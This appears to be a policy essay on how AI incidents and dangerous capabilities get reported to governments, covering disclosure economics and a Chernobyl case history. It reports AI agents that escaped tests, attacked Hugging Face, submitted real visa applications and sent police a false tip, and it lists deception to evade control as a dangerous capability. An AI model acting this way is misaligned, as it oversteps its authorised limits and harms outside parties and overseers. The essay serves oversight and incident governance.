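# Warning Governments of AI Dangers, and Why States Cannot Be Relied On to Report Their Own

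## How a warning reaches a government

A government can act on a danger only once it learns of it, and someone else learns of most technological dangers first. States have spent decades writing rules about who must tell whom, and how fast, when an epidemic starts or a nuclear plant fails. Artificial intelligence (AI) has far fewer such rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that handle many different tasks. California and New York have since passed their own laws. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and only afterwards put an official in charge of designing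 a way for them to do it.

An alert tells a government, or another party at risk, about a danger in time for it to act. With AI, the first person in a position to send one usually works for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. These companies have often been slow to send alerts. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI and other firms then disclosed a series of further breakouts, often weeks or months late, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

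### What there is to warn about

People define "AI incident" differently, and the definition determines which events they report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an incident only if an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to harm. It classes events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as "hazards" (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026). The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes both alleged harm and near harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions with those in law. It finds the definition in the European Union's AI Act close to the OECD's, since a "serious incident" under the Act is primarily one in which the harm has already happened.

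Three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, instead define incidents by loss of control. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). A "control incident" occurs when an agent compromises the limits its operator set by taking significant actions that nobody instructed, whether or not any outsider is harmed. If an attacker tricked the agent into the action, the agencies treat the action as instructed and look for the cause elsewhere.

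A case that Hoefer describes shows how much the wording of the definition matters. An Anthropic model was being tested on filling in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. The case appears to meet the agencies' definition, though it would barely count under one that requires harm.

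The wider usage suits the subject of warnings better, because a warning that waits for harm is usually late. An AI incident, then, is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its authorised limits, whether or not harm followed. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The categories overlap: an agent that breaks out of a test and happens to damage nothing has produced both. (NIST, NSA and CISA draw the boundary differently, and keep "near-miss" for events that stopped short of a control incident altogether.)

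Some of the most important warnings concern dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that would enable severe harm. Developers learn of them from testing, before any harm occurs. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an American early-warning system, takes its examples from a 2023 executive order that is no longer in force. They include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought such definitions were too vague to work with.

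### Six steps, and the time they take

Every warning, whatever its subject, passes through the same six steps. Someone notices something, someone judges it serious, and someone with the authority to pass it on decides to do so. The message then has to reach the right person, who has to believe it and act on it. A failure at any step stops the warning, but a warning can get through all six and still come too late, as in this invented example.

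| Day | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | An agent under test at a developer in country A leaves a hidden way into the network of a hospital supplier in country B |
| 19 | Notice | An engineer finds the traffic in old logs |
| 25 | Judge | The security team concludes that the agent did it and that it matters |
| 36 | Decide | Executives take legal advice and agree to tell country A's government |
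| 38 | Transmit | The report reaches the right office by way of a wrong one |
| 46 | Believe | Officials obtain the logs and check them |
| 48 | Act | Officials have the developer halt similar tests, and begin to discuss telling country B |
| 70 | Decide to act, again | Country A takes 14 days to decide and 1 to send; country B takes 6 to check and 1 to have the supplier close the hole |

Suppose criminals find the hole on day 55. The supplier closes it 15 days too late, although each step in the chain took less than three weeks. If the engineer had read the logs on day 2 and everyone afterwards had taken the same time as before, the supplier would have closed the hole on day 53. A message sent directly from the developer to the supplier on day 36 would have worked just as well.

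A trigger is a written condition that obliges someone to send an alert. It is meant to shorten the middle of this sequence by leaving less to the judgement of people who might prefer to wait. For example, the World Health Organization's rules require a state to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) present this simple trigger as a model for AI in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Triggers also govern escalation, which means passing a report to a body with more authority or across a border.

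The threshold for mandatory reporting is disputed, and near misses are the hard case. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, prefers to leave most near misses to voluntary channels. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad mandatory requirements obscure important reports and discourage companies from volunteering early signs. The Forum's members, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would have to meet these requirements, so they have an obvious interest in keeping them narrow. But *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which favours stronger reporting requirements, also warns that unclear definitions could overwhelm the people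 who receive the reports.

A government office can receive a report and believe it, yet have nobody whose job is to respond. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about reporting mandates in general. The 2024 proposal gives a specific example from Washington, where no agency was clearly responsible for newer risks such as deception by AI models. It recommends that "finders" report to a government "coordinator", who would pass the noteworthy reports to "defender" agencies able to act on them.

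### Three links

The invented example combines messages between a developer and its own government, between that government and other governments, and from a government to the public, companies and anyone else at risk. These are different kinds of message.

Self-reporting is the disclosure of an event by the state or company that caused it or in which it happened. For a state, this means telling other governments and the public. With AI, what a state can tell them usually depends on what the developer has told it. This makes a state's silence hard to judge, because from abroad a government that knows nothing looks the same as one that is hiding something.

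Messages can also bypass intermediaries. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach in 2026, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by an executive of the security company Mitiga. The American guidance encourages such direct contact. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it advises companies to notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised, meet their legal duties to report to government, volunteer further details to NIST and the NSA, and share information publicly. This advice is for companies, so governments that want to warn each other need their own arrangements, such as an incident channel (a standing line between named offices of two governments) of the kind that the United States announced with China in September 2026.

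### Why AI makes the first step hard

An AI incident usually begins on the developer's own machines. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare publicly released models with models that a company uses only internally. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors all produce information about a released model, but not about an internal one. Outsiders learn about an internal model only when the company chooses to tell them, though it may run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than any model the public can use. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

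*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also finds that policymakers are ill-equipped to measure or govern these internal risks. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further, arguing that a company could train and even release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. This is an inference from how little officials can see, and no one has documented such a case.

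The developer may not notice a problem either. Companies run layers of automated filters on their systems' inputs and outputs, which catch a great deal that people could not but also miss things. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. This figure is only a rough guide, because a fault in a cloud service differs from an agent exceeding its limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of what they build, and therefore calls for outside evaluators.

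Even a developer that looks in the right place may be unsure what it has found. A dangerous capability first appears as a test result, and somebody has to decide whether the result is bad enough to pass on. Several companies have published thresholds for this decision, but according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), the thresholds differ substantially between developers, and there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. After release, a developer may see its model help a user with a weapon but cannot see what the user does next, because any harm happens outside its systems. Gomez and colleagues conclude that some triggers should apply before harm occurs. They would reserve these for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the risk and its result.

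Finally, an AI danger can arise without anything physical crossing a border. Fallout from the Chernobyl reactor set off instruments in Sweden before the Soviet government announced the accident, but a worrying test result in a company's files emits nothing. There are therefore fewer opportunities for independent detection, which means learning of an event from a source that the state or company concerned does not control. The exception is when an AI agent gets into someone else's computers, because the victim may have records of it. By the rough count in the TechRadar column, about half of the agent incidents that came to light in 2026 affected an outside party. If that count is roughly right, the rest had no outside victim to raise the alarm.

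### Credible and timely

An alert's credibility depends on the source's access to the facts, its interests, and the checkable evidence it offers. A single source is rarely strong on all three. A developer has the best access to its own models but also a strong interest in how the facts are presented. An outside evaluator has less access but, as Bommasani and colleagues stress, fewer commercial ties to the company.

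A government is more likely to believe a warning from a source it distrusts if it can check the evidence. For an incident, that evidence is mostly logs, and it matters who wrote them. The American guidance, as summarized by National Law Review, calls for time-stamped, tamper-resistant records and for humans to verify the key facts. The TechRadar column adds that an agent's account of its own conduct is only a claim, whereas the log on the system it entered is evidence the agent did not write. For a dangerous capability, the natural check is to rerun the test, which a government can do only if it has the staff and access to the model.

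An alert is timely if it arrives while action can still help, which no fixed number of days defines. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia. The company detected it only in late September, 72 days later according to the TechRadar column, and told the police in early October. Hoefer uses the episode to distinguish the clock that starts with the incident from the clocks for detection and notification. A rule that gives a company a set time to report after discovery does not limit how long discovery takes. Some failures may leave too little time for people to relay a warning at all. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

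Making a warning credible takes time, which conflicts with sending it quickly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Sending a short first message and the analysis later eases the conflict, but the recipient still has to decide how much to do on limited evidence.

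Several kinds of evidence help show whether states can do all this when the bad news is their own. Theoretical work examines when a state gains by hiding bad news and when a listener should believe a warning. Case histories, especially of Chernobyl, show what officials did with news they did not want. Statistical studies compare what states reported with what outsiders measured. The AI incidents of 2026 show who knew what and when, and researchers have begun to test the wording of AI reporting rules against real events.

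## Theory: when hiding pays and when a warning is believed

A state that learns of a dangerous event on its own territory has reasons to keep quiet. Other countries may ban its exports, investors may leave, and voters may blame the people in charge. Silence has costs too, because outsiders may find out anyway and the damage may grow while nobody helps to contain it. Economists have modelled this kind of choice for polluters, companies and countries with epidemics, and a simplified version fits on one line. A state gains by reporting if

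S − A < d(S + P) + G

S is the cost of the sanctions that follow disclosure, which here means anything outsiders do in response, from trade bans to cancelled contracts. A is the value of the help the state receives, d is the chance that outsiders discover the event if the state says nothing, P is the extra penalty for having hidden it, and G is the harm from going without help. The left side is the net cost of reporting and the right side is the expected cost of hiding. (A and G can overlap. To avoid counting the same benefit twice, let G cover the extra damage at home when no help comes, and A whatever else the help is worth, such as money or equipment.)

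The values below are invented and in arbitrary units. They illustrate how the terms interact and do not estimate any real case.

| Values | Net cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 10, A = 2, d = 0.3, P = 5, G = 1 | 8 | 5.5 | Hide |
| Same, but d = 0.7 | 8 | 11.5 | Report |
| Same as the first row, but A = 5 | 5 | 5.5 | Report |
| Same as the first row, but P = 10 | 8 | 7 | Hide |
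| Same as the first row, but S = 6 | 4 | 4.3 | Report |

The state changes its decision if the chance of discovery rises above about 0.47, but not if the penalty for hiding doubles, because it expects to incur that penalty less than a third of the time.

Rearranging the formula shows that the state reports if (1 − d)S < A + dP + G, so sanctions discourage reporting only to the extent that the state might escape them by hiding. If discovery were certain, S would drop out, and any help or any penalty for concealment would make reporting the better choice. Independent detection can therefore lead a state to report even when it catches nobody, provided that the state expects it to work.

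The formula includes harm to other countries only if they respond in a way that hurts the state. A government that cares only about its own losses will sometimes hide an event that everyone else would badly want to know about.

### Discounts for owning up

The discovery part of the formula comes from the economics of law enforcement. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an authority that inspects people at random and fines those it finds have caused harm. Anyone who confesses before being inspected pays a smaller fine and escapes inspection. An offender confesses only if the reduced fine is no larger than the full fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. With a 30% chance of detection and a full fine of 100, the reduced fine can be at most 30. A 20% discount would leave the fine at 80, and no one would confess.

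The discount need not weaken deterrence. Someone deciding whether to cause the harm expects to pay 30 either way, so the same people offend. The authority saves money because it no longer has to inspect those who confess, and offenders who dislike risk can pay a known amount instead of gambling. Kaplow and Shavell also conclude that the discount should be large when the police have little evidence and small once they have gathered a lot.

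Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why some offenders in the real world stay silent. The discount may be too small, which they think is common. Offenders may underestimate the chance of detection, or know that in their own case it really is low. Others don't know that they have anything to report, like a firm that hasn't realised that a chemical it uses is regulated as toxic. A frontier developer that hasn't read its own logs is in the same position, and no discount can induce it to report what it doesn't know.

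The model is a reasonable guide to the link between a developer and its own government, since a regulator can write a lower fine into the rules and stick to it. But a regulator controls only part of S. It cannot stop customers from leaving a company that has admitted an incident, or investors from selling its shares. If most of the cost of disclosure comes from them, even waiving the fine completely may not be enough to get the company to disclose.

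### Outbreaks, where nobody can promise leniency

This problem is worse between states. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, modelled a country with private and imperfect evidence of an outbreak. Their earlier draft, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (2007), explains the mechanics most fully. It has three players: the country, its trading partners and the World Health Organization (WHO). The country first decides how much to spend on looking for disease. If it finds an outbreak, it decides whether to tell the WHO. A report brings medical help, which makes the outbreak less likely to become an epidemic, but also trade sanctions, because the partners want to keep the disease out.

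In the basic version, the country reports if the sanctions cost it no more than the medical help saves it. Suppose the help would cut the chance of an epidemic from 40% to 10%, and an epidemic would do 20 units of damage. The help is then worth 6 units, so the country will report only if it expects sanctions of 6 units or less. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned its food. According to the draft, Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

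Kaplow and Shavell's solution is not available here, because no single authority sets both the reward and the punishment. The WHO can offer help but cannot punish a country for hiding. The trading partners can punish, but they are scattered and cannot commit to being lenient, and each wants to protect itself once a report arrives. The model also has no equivalent of P. Malani and Laxminarayan assume that nobody would impose sanctions on a country already suffering a full epidemic, partly because this would be politically unpalatable. That assumption seems too strong for a danger that mostly hurts foreigners, whose governments would have less reason to hold back.

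Two of their results are counterintuitive. One is that, in the model, countries become more willing to report when partners impose sanctions on suspicion, before any report. Vietnam imposed such sanctions in 2005, when it banned poultry from 16 countries that had not yet found avian flu in their animals. A country that already suffers from suspicion has less to lose by confirming it. In the example above, sanctions of 10 after a report would keep the country silent. If it already loses 5 by staying silent, reporting adds a loss of only 5, and the help is worth 6.

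The other is that better detection need not lead to more reporting. A more accurate test makes a report more alarming, so partners react more harshly. It also makes silence more reassuring, so they relax their measures against countries that don't report. Suppose a country loses 10 from sanctions if it reports and 5 from suspicion if it stays silent, and reporting brings help worth 6. It reports, because the help outweighs the extra loss of 5. If a better test raises the loss from sanctions to 11 and lowers the loss from suspicion to 3, the extra loss becomes 8, and the country hides what the test finds. Better tests also make medical help more useful, which encourages reporting, and Malani and Laxminarayan stress that a fall in reporting is possible rather than inevitable.

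This is consistent with the table, where a higher chance of discovery led to reporting, because the two cases differ in who does the detecting. In the outbreak model, the country runs the test and keeps the result to itself, whereas d measures what outsiders can find without the country's cooperation. Malani and Laxminarayan accordingly find that informal sources, such as rumours, are less likely than better official tests to discourage disclosure. The same distinction applies to AI. Better tests that only the developer sees give the developer more information and may make it more reluctant to share the results, but hiding becomes less attractive when outsiders have better evidence.

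### What silence gives away

So far, outsiders have drawn only crude conclusions from silence, but more careful ones would ask why the other side has said nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) use this reasoning to show that if everyone knows somebody holds a piece of news, and that person can prove it, they will reveal it voluntarily, whatever it is.

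Suppose a developer has tested a model for a dangerous capability, and the result is equally likely to be 0 (harmless), 1, 2 or 3 (severe). If the developer says nothing, the government assumes the average, 1.5. A developer with a 0 will therefore publish it. The government knows this, so it takes silence to mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. A developer with a 1 then does better to publish too, which raises the average for those still silent to 2.5, so a developer with a 2 also publishes. This process, which economists call "unravelling", leaves only developers with a 3 silent, so the government can infer their result.

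The argument depends on assumptions that Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter list in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*. Both sides must interpret the information the same way, the listener must know that the other side has it, and passing it on must be free and credible. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information. The influential one drops the assumption that outsiders know there is any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none.

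In the same example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never ran the test. A silent developer may now have nothing to hide, and the government's best estimate for one is about 1.8. Developers with a 0 or a 1 still publish. Those with a 2 or a 3 keep quiet, because the government thinks better of them than it would if it knew the truth. If the chance that no test took place falls to 10%, the estimate for a silent developer rises to about 2.5, and the developer with a 2 publishes after all. The developer with a 3 still keeps quiet, so the worst result, for which a warning matters most, is the last to be published.

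*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) shows that companies disclose more when outsiders think they are more likely to have something to disclose. A rule requiring a developer to run a test and publicly confirm that it had run it could therefore lead the developer to release the results, even if the rule didn't require their release. An inspector who only confirmed that an investigation took place would have a similar effect. Malani and Laxminarayan suggest something comparable for disease. If the WHO offered to audit countries and could credibly reveal their risk of an outbreak, the safest countries would volunteer. Partners would then grow more suspicious of the rest, which would lead the next safest to volunteer too.

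Acharya and colleagues also study when companies disclose bad news. A company may wait in the hope that good news about its industry will lift its share price. If bad news about the industry arrives first, the company discloses at once, because its own news no longer looks so bad by comparison. Bad announcements therefore cluster. The AI companies' run of disclosures after the attack on Hugging Face in 2026 fits this pattern, though the same cluster would appear if the attack had prompted them to search their old logs.

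In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, one group of participants decided whether to disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and on average they correctly predicted how receivers would react. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. Governments get little such feedback about rare disasters, so they may be no better at judging silence.

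### When words are cheap

Unravelling also requires proof. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) acknowledges that his results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements, and that many other studies assume they cannot. A warning often comes without proof, and the recipient has no quick way to check it.

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and the recipient cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides want similar things, but that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge. In a simple version of their model, the severity of a danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The recipient wants a response that matches the severity, while the sender wants one weaker by 0.1. If the recipient believed exact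 figures, the sender would understate them, so the recipient does not believe them. The sender can credibly use at most two messages, one meaning "below 0.7" and one meaning "above 0.7". If the sender wants a response weaker by 0.25 or more, no message is informative.

A developer that reports to its government may sincerely want to avoid a disaster and still prefer a milder response than officials would choose. Officials who know this can learn from the developer that a danger is serious, but they should not put much weight on its account of exactly how serious. The bias can also favor a stronger response. A state that leads in AI and warns a rival about the dangers of advanced models would benefit if the rival slowed down, so the rival has reason to discount the warning even if it is true.

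A sender can overcome this by doing something that a liar would be unwilling to do. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), a study of military threats, distinguishes two ways. A government can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by committing itself so publicly that it would suffer at home if it backed down. In Fearon's models, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also increases the risk of war.

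Fearon distinguished sinking costs from tying hands in writing about threats, but the distinction also applies to warnings. A government sinks costs if it halts its own companies' training runs when it warns others about the same danger. It ties its hands if it invites foreign experts to inspect the evidence, since they would expose a false claim. Tying hands suits an honest sender better because it seriously harms the sender only if the warning is untrue, although evidence good enough to convince a rival may reveal information the sender wants to protect for security reasons.

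A state that admits its own accident sends a costly signal, because it brings the sanctions S on itself. It would hardly do this over an accident that never happened, so the sanctions that discourage self-reporting also make it more believable. An admission may still understate the damage. Denials are harder to believe. Malani and Laxminarayan assume that a country can prove a positive test but not a negative one, because negative results are easy to fake.

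### Most alarms about rare events are false

Even an honest and well-informed sender often raises false alarms. Suppose a monitoring system looks for a serious kind of AI incident that occurs in 1% of the cases it examines. It catches 90% of the real incidents and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless cases. Out of 10,000 cases, it flags 90 of the 100 real incidents and 495 of the 9,900 harmless cases. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

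The result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The share of alarms that are real equals pq / [pq + (1 − p)f], where p is the base rate (how common real cases are), q is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When p is small, f matters much more than q. Raising detection from 90% to 100% increases the share of real alarms only from 15% to 17%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% increases it to 48%. Malani and Laxminarayan complain that official plans for pandemic influenza repeatedly stressed catching more real cases and did not mention avoiding false alarms, which also discourage reporting. A country that raises a false alarm suffers the sanctions but has no outbreak for the WHO to help with.

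A second opinion helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If another system with the same error rates flags the same case, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, the chance that the danger is real rises to about 77%. Two agencies reading the same log are not independent in this way.

A 15% chance that a warning is true can still justify action. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, the expected saving is about $3 million, so the recipient should take it. But the precaution will prove unnecessary about 85% of the time, and officials will have to explain it to people who saw only the cost. They therefore have reason to start with cheap, reversible steps, such as pausing one set of tests while someone checks the warning.

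### Warnings that nobody acted on

Research on surprise attacks and wars suggests that receiving a warning is often easier than using it well. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that the most serious mistakes in well-known intelligence failures were made most often by the leaders who received the analysis, and seldom by the people who collected the information. Betts doubted that reform could remove the problem, because evidence before an attack is usually ambiguous and contradictory evidence draws attention away from it. Making a warning system more sensitive also produces more false alarms, which make its users less attentive.

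Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020), in *Warning about War*, object to accounts that mostly blame unreceptive leaders when warnings fail. They studied warnings about violent conflict sent to the American, British and German governments and to international organisations, and treated each one as an attempt to persuade. They argue that a warning's success depends on the conflict, the political context and the relationship between sender and recipient, so a warning from a trusted source is more likely to succeed than one with the same facts from a stranger.

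Better-written warnings will achieve little if leaders are the problem, but if persuasion matters, senders can improve their chances by building relationships before a crisis and saying what they want the recipient to do. Meyer and colleagues seem closer to the truth for AI, because few officials have long experience of the subject and many warnings will come from companies they do not know well. Betts's point about false alarms holds either way. Neither work covers technological accidents. Histories of famous failures are also biased, because a warning that came before a catastrophe looks much clearer afterwards than it did among all the warnings that came to nothing.

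### A state is many people

The formula at the start of this section treats a state as one person who knows the facts and weighs the costs. It also contains quantities that nobody can observe directly, and anyone who chooses S and d after the event can make it fit any government decision. It is more useful for predicting how behaviour changes when incentives change. For example, *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) documents a fall in African countries' reports of meningitis after vaccination requirements were introduced for pilgrims to Mecca.

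The larger difficulty is that news usually starts with a junior official or an engineer and has to pass through several superiors. Each person involved makes the calculation with their own interests in mind. For a plant manager, S might mean dismissal or prison, which the manager bears alone, while G goes mostly to other people. The country could therefore gain from an early report even though nobody in a position to make one would. If four officials in a row each pass bad news up with a probability of 80%, and decide independently, the leadership hears about it only 41% of the time. A government may therefore deny an accident because it does not know that one happened.

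Local officials can also exaggerate. *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies* (Saak and Hennessy, 2016) considers local agencies that ask a higher authority for help with a suspected outbreak. The higher authority cannot grant every request, so the agencies may have an incentive to make their requests strategically. It then has to judge reports from its own staff much as a foreign government would.

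A national government can also learn of a danger and not report it abroad. In Malani and Laxminarayan's account of the SARS epidemic, health authorities in Guangdong province told the national ministry about an unusual pneumonia before China told the WHO in February 2003, and the government kept WHO teams out of the province until April. Offers of help or leniency from abroad might have changed the ministry's decision, but they would have much less influence on a local official who fears the ministry, because that official's penalties and rewards come from inside the country.

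## Case history: Chernobyl

Early on Saturday 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government made no public statement until Monday evening, after Swedish scientists had traced radioactive dust to the Soviet Union.

Historians can follow those days closely because so many of the papers survive, partly through luck. Since the Soviet Union collapsed five years later, archives have released minutes of the Politburo (the Communist Party's ruling committee), reports by the KGB security service and messages from the plant. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist elected to parliament, describes in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) copying secret minutes on a newspaper's photocopier in December 1991, while staff were loading parliament's archive into cars. She kept one of the originals and left the copy in her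 safe.

The table gives the main events in Moscow time, which was two hours ahead of Swedish time.

| Moscow time | What happened | Who knew of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Sat 26 April, 01:23 | Reactor 4 explodes | Plant staff and firefighters |
| Sat, daytime | The plant and the energy ministry send Moscow reassuring reports | Party leaders, ministries, the KGB |
| Sat, evening | A government commission arrives and finds far worse damage | The same people, now better informed |
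| Sun 27 April, 14:00 | Buses start to evacuate the town of Pripyat | Its residents, who hear few details |
| Mon 28 April, 09:30 | A detector at Sweden's Forsmark plant reacts to an employee's shoes | Forsmark's managers, who first suspect their own plant |
| Mon, after 09:00 | The Politburo decides to publish a statement | No additional outsiders |
| Mon, 15:00 | Swedish researchers narrow the source to a handful of Soviet sites | Swedish authorities |
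| Mon, 21:00 | The Soviet news agency TASS announces an accident | The world |
| Wed 14 May | Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, speaks about it on television | The world, in more detail |

### What the operators had not heard

The secrecy began years before the explosion. Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design that used water to cool the fuel. The water also absorbs some of the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, so when it boils into steam, the reaction can speed up and make more steam.

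The control rods, which operators lower into the core to slow the reaction, made this worse. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out, so an emergency shutdown could briefly strengthen the reaction at the bottom of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

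Soviet engineers knew about this effect, according to a Soviet commission's findings reprinted in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency that is usually called INSAG-7. They had measured it in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but made none. The plants did not adopt the limits he recommended on raising the rods, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. Secrecy mattered less here than the fact that people received a warning and then forgot it.

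An accident at the Leningrad plant in November 1975 is a clearer case of concealment. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel, but a ministry commission set up afterwards understood that the reactor's design was responsible and in 1976 called for urgent work on a faster shutdown system. According to the Soviet commission whose report the IAEA reprinted, nobody told the people running RBMK plants the real causes. The staff at Chernobyl therefore could not learn from the earlier accident that most resembled the one at their plant.

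Chernobyl had an earlier accident in September 1982, when a fuel channel ruptured in its first reactor. Vakuylenko (1982), the head of the KGB in Kiev, reported that the repair would take five days and that the plant had escaped high contamination. According to Rappler (2021), further files published by Ukraine's security service in 2021 show that the accident released radiation and that the KGB took measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumors". Moscow also received a warning about the plant in 1983. A *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986) includes a 1979 KGB report to the party's Central Committee about shortcomings in the plant's construction. The leadership therefore knew of problems at Chernobyl, but the reactor's operators had not been told the part they needed to know.

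The Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl* traces this habit of secrecy to the reactor's origins. The organisations that designed the RBMK also worked on nuclear weapons, and they carried over the secrecy of that work. The Soviet authorities even classified technical information about the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States.

Better-informed operators might still have made mistakes. The IAEA's advisers thought the staff showed poor judgment in critical actions, particularly in changing the test on the spot when the reactor did not reach the planned power. But the Soviet commission concluded that carrying out the proposals engineers had made after the 1983 measurements might have prevented the accident.

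### Calm reports on a Saturday

The first accounts to reach Moscow were too optimistic. Vitaly Vorotnikov, a Politburo member, wrote in his diary that the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, had reported the fire out and the reactor undamaged. *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (Makukhin, 1986), written by the first deputy energy minister, gave the Central Committee a similar picture. It said that firefighters had put out the fire by 03:30, that staff were cooling the core, and that a directorate of the health ministry saw no need to evacuate the town.

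The core had in fact been blown apart. Bryukhanov's report, *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP* (1986), describes collapsed walls and a collapsed roof, and puts the end of the fire at 06:00. The ministry's account of the fire was therefore more optimistic than the plant's, though Makukhin may have meant only part of the fire.

It is hard to tell how much of this was lying. A director who tells Moscow that his reactor is intact may be protecting himself, or may be unable to believe that it has been destroyed. The evidence about radiation is more damning. Vladimir Gubarev, a journalist who wrote a secret letter to the Central Committee after visiting the site, said that the radiation situation in Pripyat was clear within an hour. He also said that local authorities could do nothing without orders from Moscow. These officials had sent Moscow information that made such orders seem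 unnecessary.

The Soviet leadership learned the truth by sending its own people. A commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, flew out on Saturday. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, later told his colleagues that the information had been more or less calm until the commission arrived. The leadership then decided to evacuate Pripyat, and the buses left about 36 hours after the explosion.

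Official reports still contained errors. On Monday Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, told the Politburo (1986) that staff had been following regulations and that specialists suspected a hydrogen explosion. He also said only 5,000 of Pripyat's 45,000 residents remained there and the authorities were providing for the rest. But figures from Ukraine's health ministry in Serdyuk (1986), *Some First-Priority Questions in Connection with the Situation in the Region*, show that 27,500 people were evacuated to two nearby districts, while about 20,000 others had left separately, which must have made it harder for doctors to find and examine them.

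### Sweden finds out

Fallout had reached Sweden on Sunday. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), levels began to rise that day at some of the country's 25 permanent monitoring stations, but the institute did not start collecting their data systematically until Monday. Even a country with excellent instruments therefore lost most of a day because nobody was checking the readings.

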